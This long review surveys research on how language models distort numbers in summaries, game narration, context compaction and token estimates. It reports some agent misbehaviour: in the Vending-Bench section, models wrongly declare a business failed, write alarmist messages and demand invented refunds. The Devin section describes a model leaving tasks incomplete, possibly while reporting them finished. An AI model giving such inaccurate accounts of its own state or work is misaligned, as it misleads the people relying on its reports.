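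The odds of a broad conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles, and 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* confused odds with likelihood when it reported that models were "five times more likely" to oversimplify than experts. The odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one. If 50 of 100 expert summaries had a broad conclusion, the odds would be 1, and odds of 4.85 would mean about 83 of 100 model summaries had one, which is a large difference but well short of five times as many.

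The comparison with articles used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. The other seven models in the study were GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5, Llama 2 and 3.3, and Claude 2, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. All ten are now old, so the study is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is today.

The models differed widely even when simply asked for a summary. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 89 of the summaries by Llama 3.3, 65 by GPT-4o, 41 by GPT-4.5, 40 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The distinction is slight for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since GPT-4.5 produced only one more broad summary and did differ significantly.

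The measure also counts slight changes in wording as exaggeration. Changing "surgery was associated with" a lower cancer risk to "surgery is associated with" counts as a broader claim, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. *Generics in science communication*, a later survey, found that models rate sweeping scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts do. The researchers suggest this may be why models write so many.

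The two studies of wording got conflicting results from setting the temperature to 0. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, it cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found that it made certainty distortion more common, mostly by strengthening claims. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that asking models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. A developer should therefore test either remedy on the model they use before relying on it.

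Losing context can matter even if every remaining figure is right. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini summarize 300 sections of company filings at about 4% of their original length. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. Two other models then judged whether each text supported a positive, neutral or negative view of the company. Their verdicts on the summary and the original differed in 31.5% of cases, while rereading the original changed the verdict in 7.0%.

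Putting the missing context back restored the original verdict in 37% of the cases where it had changed, compared with only 16% to 19% when the same number of other facts were added. Whether a summary made companies look better or worse depended on which model had written it.

### Wording compared with digits

In one study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no number errors in about 2,050 claims about credit cards, but in another it changed the certainty of two-thirds of the scientific findings it rewrote as news. These results might suggest that models exaggerate in words and not in digits.

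But these studies measure different things. Gupta's program checked whether a number was on a list. Belem and colleagues measured how confident a sentence sounds, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how widely a conclusion applies, and Wang and colleagues sorted errors by kind without counting how many chances the models had to make each. The instructions differed too. Gupta gave the model a list of permitted numbers and told it not to round, while the basic news prompt was to change the style, with no instruction about certainty. The evidence is consistent with models exaggerating more in wording than in numbers, but does not establish that they do.

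A direct test would measure the error in the digits and the error in the wording on the same reports. The developer of the space game could ask a model to describe the fuel in a sentence that includes the percentage, and compare that percentage with the gauge. Readers would then guess how full the tank is from the same sentence with the number hidden. If the gauge reads 37%, the model writes "barely 37% left" and the readers guess 15% on average, the digits have an error of 0 and the wording has an error of −22 points. Readers would also need to guess from a neutral sentence, because people who know nothing about the tank may guess low anyway.

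## Keeping count in games and simulations

A model that runs a text game often has to keep the game's numbers itself, whereas one that explains credit card recommendations can copy its figures from a solver. Each turn, the game model must read the old value, work out how the latest event changes it, write the new value, and tell a story that fits. According to *Orchestrated Reality* (2026), nearly every such system lets the narrator state facts about the world in free prose, with no validated record behind them.

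Suppose an adventurer starts with 30 hit points, which measure health, and 50 gold coins. The model tracks the hit points correctly but makes one mistake with the gold.

| Turn | Event | True hit points | True gold | Model's gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | A goblin's blow costs 8 hit points, and the adventurer takes its 12 gold | 22 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | The adventurer buys a potion for 20 gold and regains 5 hit points | 27 | 42 | 62 |
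| 3 | A trap costs 9 hit points, and the adventurer pays a toll of 14 gold | 18 | 28 | 48 |

In turn 2, the model describes the purchase and adds the hit points but doesn't deduct the price. In turn 3, it subtracts the toll correctly, but its gold total is still 20 coins too high and will stay that way even if it handles every later purchase correctly. The error changes size only when an event multiplies or divides the total. If a thief steals half the gold, the true total is 14 and the model's is 24, so the error shrinks to 10. If a spell had doubled the gold instead, the error would have grown to 40.

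The number of errors depends on how a tester counts. A tester who compares each turn with the model's own previous total finds one error, the missed payment, while one who compares each total with the true total finds two and would find more in every later turn. The story can also contradict a correct total, for instance if the model records 28 coins correctly and then writes that the purse is empty.

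### Models as game engines

*RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on running role-playing games whose rules a program could check. The games had numerical variables, such as a character's skill or level of trust, each with a starting value and upper and lower limits. Each event had a condition for happening, a condition for succeeding, and fixed effects on the variables.

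In each round, the model listed the events that started or ended, narrated the scene, offered the player three actions, and wrote out the updated variables. A simulated player picked an action at random. The researchers stopped the games after ten rounds.

The program then calculated an error rate for the variables in each round:

variable update error rate = variables updated incorrectly / all variables

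In turn 2 of the example above, the gold is wrong and the hit points are right, so the rate is 1/2. Yu and colleagues also report the share of rounds with no rule errors, which is a stricter measure because one wrong variable, or one event that should not have happened, is enough to exclude a round. GPT-4o scored how interesting the narration was, and the researchers converted its scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

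| Model | Interest | Rounds with no rule error | Variable update error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.722 | 11.3% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.602 | 55.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.538 | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 69.3% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.502 | 27.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.496 | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.466 | 20.4% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.420 | 16.2% | 28.4% |

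Models that narrated more vividly did not generally make more bookkeeping errors. Across all eight models, the correlation between interest score and error-free rounds is almost exactly zero. That figure depends heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest interest score and the fewest error-free rounds. Without Claude, the correlation is about +0.6, so among the other seven the more interesting narrators tended to make fewer errors.

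Claude's lead in interest is also doubtful, because people who rated a sample of 20 games gave Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same score, 0.856. Claude was the best of the eight models at following the conditions for events, with an error rate of 6.2%. It had trouble writing the new numbers, which could have many causes besides its style.

A fairer test would change only how one model narrates. Yu and colleagues came close by raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 0.8. Interest rose from 0.502 to 0.538, and the share of error-free rounds fell from 69.3% to 64.3%, with a low of 62.9% at an intermediate temperature. But temperature affects the choice of digits as well as adjectives, so the model might have made the extra errors even if its narration had not become more interesting.

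All eight models are now old, and the error rate records neither the direction nor the size of a mistake.

### The same events as a summary and as a story

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) compares summaries and stories that the same model wrote from the same news article. The study used about 2,000 articles and three small recent models, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each story took the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim or an outside observer.

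A program that used no language model judgement then searched for absolute time expressions, such as dates. In the summaries, 12% of these expressions did not appear in the article, compared with 66% in the stories. Both forms had almost the same number of time expressions per 100 words, so the models had mostly replaced the original times in the stories rather than leaving them out.

The 66% figure overstates how much the models invented, because the program matched exact text and would count a reworded date as new. The instructions also gave the storyteller more freedom than the summariser. Still, the gap is large, and differences between models cannot explain it. The comparison covers times, not quantities such as fuel or gold, and the researchers did not measure whether the new times were earlier or later than the real ones.

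### Longer stories

A longer game gives a narrator more chances to make mistakes. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that consistency errors in generated stories grow roughly in proportion to length, so the number per page stays about the same. Errors may grow faster in simulations where each state is predicted from the last. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes errors that compound as such simulations lengthen. *From Word to World* (2025) therefore tests whether models stay consistent over long runs, whereas earlier work mostly checked whether they predicted the next state correctly.

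Keeping notes on the state of the story helps less with numbers than with other details. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) compares two ways of writing long fiction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One relies on a rolling summary of the story so far, and the other tracks its state explicitly. These are the contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of 100,000 words:

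| Type of detail | Rolling summary | State tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Characters' appearance | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Names | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Quantities | 1.72 | 1.38 |

At 50,000 words, tracking the state made contradictions about quantities slightly more common (1.74, against 1.55 without tracking). A 100,000-word novel would contain roughly 14 to 17 of them with or without tracking. These errors can't be classed as overcounts or undercounts, because a story has no record to check them against.

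Players can make consistency even harder. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a player deliberately tried to push a story based on *Iron Man* off course, and most models contradicted the established plot within five turns. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns. A human author handled all 19 of the player's interventions and reached the end without a contradiction, so the task was possible. The results cover facts and plot commitments in general, with no separate figures for numerical errors.

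### Counting without a written total

A player may also ask for a total that nobody wrote down, such as how many arrows they have fired since the game began. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tests the simplest form of this task by giving 205 models strings of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asking how many there are. It defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which the model gives the exact count more often than not.

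The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell suddenly, from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. Claude Fable 5, for instance, counted correctly up to 317 items apart from a few isolated slips, then failed within a narrow band. The median capacity rose only 1.6-fold from the earliest group of models to the latest, while the median context window grew about 80-fold.

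Extra reasoning did not help on the whole. Among 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the reasoning versions typically used 224 times as many tokens. The likely reason is that the items are identical, so a model that writes "20 so far" cannot easily find the twentieth "a" again.

Events in a game usually differ, and the model can write down the total after each one. Three of the models could follow streams of updates several times longer than their counting capacity when they could write down the running value. When models had to track objects that swapped places, reasoning increased the length they could handle in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6. A narrator that writes the gold total every turn should therefore do much better than one that counts the purchases at the end of the evening. But the models in *RPGBENCH*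 wrote out every variable each round, and three of them still got more than a quarter wrong.

Wrong counts ran both too high and too low. Besides small slips, many were off by a round amount, such as 100 too high, 100 too low or 50 too low, and the pattern differed between companies. Others landed on a round number regardless of the true count. In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan found that failing models often gave values such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. The most common guess was 500, which is too high for a list of 300 but too low for a list of 800.

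In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that they could recover the count from the internal activations of two models of about 30 billion parameters, even when the model's answer was wrong. They used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to estimate the count from the activations. The activation patterns for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for small counts, which would make large counts harder to tell apart when the model writes its answer. Suppressing some components in the late layers improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20%.

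Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found a similar result for arithmetic in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They trained probes on three-digit addition and could decode both the answer the model was about to give and the correct one. They also used the probes to predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right.

The later counting study suggests that the surviving count is only approximate. In six open-weight models, once the true count passed the model's capacity, the estimate from the early layers kept rising, but more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. No probe in any layer gave the exact count. Game developers can make little direct use of this finding, since most commercial models do not expose their activations, but it suggests that some errors arise late, when the model turns a rough internal quantity into digits.

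### A false belief that became a crisis

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine models on running a simulated vending machine business, with five runs per model. An agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock by email and told a second agent to fill the machine. It could check its balance and stored stock at any time. The best-known case of dramatic narration in a simulation occurred in this study and began with a misunderstanding about a delivery.

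Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run, it assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date given in an email. They were due later that day, so its attempt to fill the machine failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

Sonnet instead concluded that the business was failing. It also misremembered the condition for ending the simulation as ten days without sales, when it was actually ten days of being unable to pay the fee. It wrote to imaginary executives about a "Critical Business Failure", announced that it had closed the business, and then tried to report the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

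The amounts of money in these messages were probably correct. In one, Sonnet listed $24 as stolen and $476 as under attack. These add up to $500, the starting balance, and $476 was also the lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run. At $2 a day, $476 would have paid the fee for another 238 days, so Sonnet's own message included the figure that disproved its story.

Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly demanded $30,926.50 from a supplier that had in fact delivered the goods. The sum included $272.50 for the products, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. The fees and the total are correct, but Haiku had no grounds for demanding a refund and invented the $30,500.

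Gemini 1.5 Pro got the amount itself wrong. After a similar misunderstanding, it wrote that it was down to its "last few dollars" when it still had roughly $250, about half its starting balance. This error is very similar to that of the invented ship's narrator, who writes "barely 10% left" at 37%.

In all three cases, the false belief came before the dramatic language, so the language cannot have caused the original mistake. It may have made recovery harder, because each alarmed message stayed in the agent's context and made another more likely. A full memory does not explain the failures either. On average, Sonnet kept making sales for 51 days after its memory filled, and across the models, the day memory filled was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.17).

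Backlund and Petersson chose these excerpts to illustrate failed runs and did not count how often agents misstated their balance. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The excerpts show that a model can describe an ordinary situation as a catastrophe, but not how often this happens or whether current models still do it.

### Drift towards scarcity

An experiment in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) directly measures whether a narrator makes supplies sound lower than they are. Bronder built a text adventure in which the player starts with a budget of 18 to 96 units for exploring. Claude Haiku 4.5 narrates and GLM-5.2 plays. A game engine tracks the budget and does all the subtraction, so the narrator doesn't have to keep a running count.

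Bronder ran 60 games of each of five versions of the game. In four versions, the narrator described the budget as a lantern that burns down as the player spends. One of these was written as a saga, one as an incident report, one as a work log, and one in no particular style. In the fifth version, the narrator had no particular style and gave the budget as a plain number. In every version, the narrator's instructions let mood colour a value but never contradict it.

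GLM-5.2 then extracted every mention of the budget from 5,181 passages of narration. A program compared these mentions with the engine's record, using rules Bronder fixed in advance. It treated "a third left" as exactly one third, and accepted any value that differed from the record by no more than 1.5 units or a twelfth of the starting budget, whichever was larger.

The program found 407 contradictions, and 387 of them (95%) understated what was left. About one in ten passages from the lantern games contained a contradiction. The errors were concentrated where the lantern was at least three-quarters full, and the most common wrong values were a third, a half and a quarter. For example, the story might describe a lantern with 90% of its light left as half burned.

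When the narrator wrote the budget in numerals, the number was wrong in only 12 of 3,636 passages. Two of those gave the amount spent as the amount left, and six gave an invented number. This is the nearest thing so far to a comparison of digits and wording in the same reports, and nearly all the errors were in the wording.

The style of narration seemed to matter, though less than the lantern did:

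| Budget shown as | Style | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Saga | 149 |
| Lantern | None | 117 |
| Lantern | Work log | 92 |
| Lantern | Incident report | 47 |
| Plain number | None | 2 |

The saga produced three times as many contradictions as the incident report, which fits the idea that a dramatic style encourages scarcity. But a narrator with no set style produced more contradictions than the work log, so contradictions don't require a dramatic style. The clearest comparison is between the two versions with no set style, where replacing the lantern with a number cut the contradictions from 117 to 2.

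Bronder describes the pattern as a narrator that adds drama when the situation has none. The limits of the scale could also explain part of this. When a lantern is 90% full, a report can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so any error larger than 10 points must be an understatement. A narrator that tended to write "half" regardless of the true level would produce the same result.

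Such a narrator would also write "half" when the lantern was nearly out, which would be too high. According to Bronder, the narration was accurate at that stage, which favours the dramatic explanation. However, the narrator tended to use plain numerals by then, and it got numerals right at every stage. Few games reached that stage, either. The player used up the budget in only 39 of the 240 lantern games, and typically stopped with 29% to 44% left in the others.

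The clustering at familiar fractions is also weaker evidence than it looks. About 66% of the wrong values were within 4 percentage points of a quarter, a third, a half, two thirds or three quarters, but those bands cover 40% of the scale, so 40% of the values would fall there if they were spread evenly. People, like models, describe a lantern in simple fractions, because "eleven twentieths of its light" would sound absurd in any style.

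The false scarcity had disappeared by the end of the games, when the median gap between the last readable mention of the budget and its true value was zero in every version. Players in the unstyled lantern game stopped with a median of 19 units left, compared with 7 for those who saw a number, but a wrong final figure cannot be the reason. Misleading descriptions earlier in the game might have made them cautious, but Bronder has not yet tested this.

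Bronder treats the drift as a hypothesis, since it comes from one small narrator model in one invented world and nobody has repeated the experiment. Bronder also looked for earlier measurements of how narrative style distorts numbers and found none, which is the largest gap in the evidence on dramatic narration. There seems to be no comparable test of a larger model, or of other quantities that stories often count down, such as hit points in a fight or seconds on a bomb timer.

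*Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (2025) uses 4,071 recorded game states, in which entries such as "80/80 HP; Healthy" give a character's hit points both as a number and as a word. A researcher could use these records to have several models narrate each fight, with and without numerals, and calculate the signed error at every level of health. Characters close to death would best distinguish a tendency to write "half" from a tendency to dramatize, because only the first would make them sound healthier than they are.

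## Numbers passed through repeated summaries

An agent that counts correctly can still lose the count when its history outgrows the context window. Most agent programs then use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a language model writes the summary from the whole history, following a fixed instruction. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) names summarisation as the default in the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

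Compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and a model may not keep the same details on a second try. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Slipstream* that Anthropic recommends compacting some kinds of work at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, so a long job may go through many rounds.

### How an exact figure disappears

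Suppose an agent is checking a company's customer records, and its history contains the line "412 of 1,150 records checked". The first summary shortens this to "about 400 of 1,150", and the second to "over a third of the records". Both are correct, since 412 rounds to 400 and 400 is 34.8% of 1,150, but the agent's context no longer contains the exact count, which a manager might ask for.

The agent cannot work it out either, because different histories can lead to the same summary. If the agent had checked 389 records, the first summary would also have been "about 400". *KVMem* (2026) expresses this as

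C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are two histories and C is the summary of each. Rounded to the nearest hundred, "about 400" fits every count from 350 to 449. "Over a third" fits every count from 384 to 574, if the reader takes it to mean less than half and still knows the total. A model could write "412" at this point only by luck. *Vital Insight* (2024) reports a real case in which a model had trouble with heart-rate figures because earlier levels of summary had dropped the detailed readings.

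Rounding also affects later counts. If the agent checks another 200 records after the first summary and adds them to the rounded 400, it reports 600 when the true figure is 612. Had the original count been 388, the same rounding would have made the later total 12 too high, so rounding to the nearest hundred can cause errors in either direction. Dropping a qualifier causes an error whose direction is predictable from the qualifier. If the next summary shortens "over a third" to "a third", the implied count falls to 383, while shortening "nearly half" to "half" raises it.

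A check that allows small errors could miss the drift. *CHI* (2026), a method for scoring summaries, accepts figures within 5% of the source, so "about 400" passes for 412. That is reasonable when a summary is compared with the original. But if a developer compared each summary only with the previous one, three successive 5% drops would all pass, and 412 would become 353.

An error in a figure is also harder to catch once a model has put the figure into words. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain of models doing financial analysis, each of which saw only the previous one's text. The chance that a false claim escaped detection rose from 24.6% to 89.3% along the chain, as the models turned checkable figures into confident prose. Checking only at the end reduced the share of false claims that survived only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%.

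### Which values survive

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls the gradual loss of detail "summarization drift". Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured it on decisions of the kind that come up in a software project. They wrote an 88-turn conversation containing 20 decisions that differed from the usual choice, each stated once. Some were numerical, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of 3, and a promise to answer 95% of requests within 73 milliseconds instead of 100. Others were not, such as a ban on Redis, a popular database. A model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model then summarised the summary. These are the averages over five runs:

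| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Correct | Partly correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9× | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17× | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31× | 46% | 1% | 53% |

The retry limit was among the decisions lost by the third round. Zahn and Chana do not score numerical decisions separately, so the test cannot show whether they are lost more or less often than others.

It also leaves open what replaces a lost value. Zahn and Chana write that the model silently goes back to the default, but their scoring has no category for a default value. They base the claim on the fact that every decision in the test was unusual. If they are right, the errors would not all have the same sign. Going back to the usual figure would make the retry limit 4 too low and the response time 27 milliseconds too high.

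In a second experiment in the same paper, Zahn and Chana did test recall of numbers after compaction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented drug measurements, such as a binding affinity of 47.3 nM, and had it compress about 111,000 characters into 3,000. They then asked for 20 of the values. The model gave 8 correctly and said it did not have the other 12.

The 8 correct answers are hard to believe as a sample of the whole list. If 40% of the 2,000 values had survived, the summary would have held 800 of them in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters each, with no room for the names of the drugs. The score also conflicts with the paper's own repeat of the test on several models:

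| Compression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2× | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5× | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10× | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20× | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Here Sonnet 4.5 answered nothing correctly at 5× compression or beyond, which conflicts with the earlier report that it scored 40% at 37×. The broad result is still credible, because a short paragraph can't hold most of the values in a long list. Lack of space is not the only cause, though. A summary half as long as the list can hold nearly half the values, so GPT-5.4 probably scored 0% at 2× because it described the data in general terms.

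The first test produced no wrong answers, which fits other evidence that compaction errors are usually omissions and seldom changes to facts. In *TRUSTMEM* (2026), the most reliable system for updating an agent's notes left something out in 8.08% of updates, distorted a fact in 0.14% and invented one in 0.01%. Chen and colleagues attribute about 90% of the compaction failures in their tests to omissions.

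Whether an omission leads to a wrong number probably depends on what the agent has to do next. If someone asks for the binding affinity of an invented drug, there is no usual value, and the model can say it doesn't know. But if the agent is writing code to retry a failed request, it needs some limit, and 3 is an obvious choice.

Summaries also lose more when the history is longer. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid user instructions in histories, most of them 100,000 tokens long, and found that only 17% survived a single compaction on average. The 91% survival in Zahn and Chana's first round came from a much shorter conversation of about 23,000 characters, or roughly 6,600 tokens. When Wang and colleagues cut one set of histories to 10,000 tokens, survival rose to about 90%. The summaries stayed about the same length however long the history was, so each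 instruction in a long history was less likely to be included.

Stressing an instruction helped somewhat. In one setup, introducing instructions with "This is an important constraint" raised the share that survived summarization from 9.1% to 22.0%. Keeping a separate list worked much better. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting instruction to the list, which the program attached to every summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived. None of these experiments tested numbers, but a developer could keep a retry limit or a record count in the same way.

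Compaction can also help an agent find the right figure. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that tended to answer too early. In runs where a tool had returned the correct value, compaction lowered their rate of wrong answers by 4 percentage points, perhaps because the value stood out more in a short summary.

### Shortening and repetition

A value can disappear because a summary is short or because a model has rewritten the text many times. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) comes close to testing repetition alone. A strong model restated a message in full six times in a row, and questions about the final version still recovered at least 97.3% of the facts. For most message formats, nearly all of the small loss came in the first rewriting. Strong models can therefore repeat facts with little loss when they don't have to leave any out.

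In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a small model with 1.5 billion parameters read a document containing 12 facts and periodically replaced its notes with a new summary. At the end, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it summarised most often. When the program kept the original text and looked up the relevant part, recall was about 95%. The researchers expect the same pattern in larger models but did not test any.

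*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared notes that a model wrote once, from all its past work, with notes that it revised after every problem. By the tenth round, an agent using the revised notes solved only 52.6% of the problems it had solved before, while performance with the notes written once did not decline. One remedy, proposed in *ConCise* (2026), is to add new conclusions below the old ones without rewriting them. A line such as "412 of 1,150 checked at 14:00" would then stay intact, although the list would keep growing.

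### Retelling experiments

Two studies tested much longer chains, using tasks other than summarizing. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts from each of three sources (news, book summaries and film scripts) and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To measure factual accuracy, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each version into small claims and check them against the original.

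Accuracy fell in every language. On the news articles, it fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. In the hardest chain, which passed each text through four languages and used both models, only about 5% of the claims in the tenth version matched the original. Chains that only rephrased the text in English also lost accuracy.

Temperature made a large difference. In a French chain with 30 news articles, accuracy at a temperature near 0 dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. Prompts that told the model not to add, omit or change anything also preserved more facts.

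Mohamed and colleagues did not score numbers separately, but their main example contains one. The original article described a lorry whose load wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth version, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The digits stayed the same through 100 rounds while the currency and the meaning changed, so a program that checked only for "50,000" would have found no error. The accuracy score, by contrast, would not penalize a version that dropped the sum, because it checks the claims that remain in the text.

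In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) asked whether repeated rewriting pulls texts towards a common end point. They started with 20 texts and had six models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from them for 50 steps, with five runs of each combination. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and located the end points with the same straight-line fit as in the fuel example.

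Every combination had an end point. The pull toward it was strongest for toxicity, which fell quickly to almost zero, and weakest when the model only had to rephrase. The end points also differed between models, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B making texts shorter on average and GPT-4o mini and Mixtral making them longer.

These are properties of the text as a whole. Perez and colleagues did not track any number in it, so their results don't show whether a count of 412 would drift, or in which direction. But they found that a bias too small to notice in one rewriting can dominate after 50. Belem and colleagues found something similar for certainty in medical text, where repeated paraphrasing brought back a bias that careful instructions had mostly removed.

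### Checking a summary against what the agent does next

Normally an agent stops while a model writes the summary, then continues from it, so nobody can see what the agent would have done with its full history. In Chen and colleagues' system, the agent keeps working from the full history while the summary is being written, usually for two to four steps. A second model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans that those steps relied on. If something is missing or wrong, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

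Chen and colleagues tested this with two open-weight models on coding and web research. The success rate rose in all 12 setups, by between 1.3 and 8.8 percentage points, with one of the largest gains from 22.0% to 30.8%. The tasks also took up to 39.7% less time. Letting the agent continue without the check saved time but left accuracy about the same, so the improvement in accuracy came from the check.

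One of the published errors resembles the £50,000 example. An agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary kept the height and changed the name to Jeffrey Hudson. The agent then searched for the wrong man.

The check is less suited to status reports, because it can catch a missing figure only if the agent uses that figure within the next few steps. An agent may not need its count of 412 records until it writes a report hours later.

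For that kind of figure, an obvious loss may be better than a hidden one. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compared ways of shortening a coding agent's history. When the program deleted old tool results and left a visible gap, the agent reopened files 3.8 to 5 more times per task than it did with its full history. With a summary, it reopened them only 2.35 more times, apparently because it treated the paraphrase as good enough. An approximate count such as "about 400" could have the same effect, since it doesn't prompt the agent to count again.

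To count again, an agent also needs a record of what it has done. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that agents depend less on the wording of a summary when their progress is stored outside the context, for example in files. If the agent marks each customer record it checks, a search for the marks will return 412 even if the number in the summaries is wrong.

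## Estimating tokens, cost and time the model cannot see

An agent that loses count of the customer records it has checked can recount them if it marked each one. But it cannot see the time, the space left in its context window, or its own speed unless software puts that information in the context. It also has no way to look up the cost of steps it has not yet taken.

A model cannot work out from a piece of text how long it took to generate, because the speed depends on the equipment running the model. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives an example in which the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home graphics card.

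Tokens are less hidden, because the model has read or written every one of them, but models count long sequences badly. In the counting tests described earlier, the median model lost count of identical items after about 50, and an agent's history can run to 100,000 tokens or more. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, its software also removes a model's earlier reasoning from the window in later turns. The customer has already paid for those tokens, so the total in the window differs from the total on the bill.

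A program can report exactly how many tokens are left in the context window, but how many a job will need can only be forecast until the job ends, and even an ideal forecaster would often miss. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If one run takes 1 million tokens and another takes 2 million, the best single forecast, about 1.4 million, is wrong by a factor of 1.4 both times. In extreme cases, some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem.

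### Tokens left in the window

The best-known case of a model misreporting a current quantity comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. When its engineers rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, they found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. If a model reported "31,400 tokens left", a user would have little reason to doubt it, because such a precise figure looks like a measurement.

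When the model estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". An agent that stops early may also report the job as finished (see the section on reports of progress and completed work).

Cognition's account establishes that the model's token counts were too low, but not whether they were typically off by 5% or 50%. Cognition published no pairs of reported and true counts, and it did not say how many sessions its account is based on.

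Instructions to keep working helped only when the engineers put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. The engineers got better results by switching on a 1-million-token context window, which was a test feature at the time, and capping each session at 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally.

The fix replaced an error that made the model hurry with a larger error in the opposite direction. Suppose a session has used 150,000 tokens. The engineers' limit leaves 50,000, but a model that assumes a window of 1 million would estimate that 850,000 remain. This is safe only if other software handles the real limit when the session reaches it. The same mismatch is easy to create by accident because the larger window is now standard for two later models, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

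A more direct remedy is to give the model the number. Anthropic's guide describes a token counter that does this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The software gives the model its total budget, then normally 200,000 tokens, at the start of a conversation and an updated count after each tool call.

The counter can still be out of date. If an update shows 165,000 tokens remaining and the model then writes 10,000, the true remainder is 155,000, but the latest figure in the window is still 165,000. The counter also doesn't show how many tokens the rest of the job will take.

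This error is odd because Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced Sonnet 4.5 with built-in tracking of available tokens. An outdated counter doesn't explain the error, since it would make the model overstate how many tokens are left. Cognition does not say whether the model inside Devin received the counter. If it didn't, training with a counter may have taught the model to write exact-looking figures even without one to copy from. That would explain why its estimates were precise but not why they were too low, and nobody seems to have tested it.

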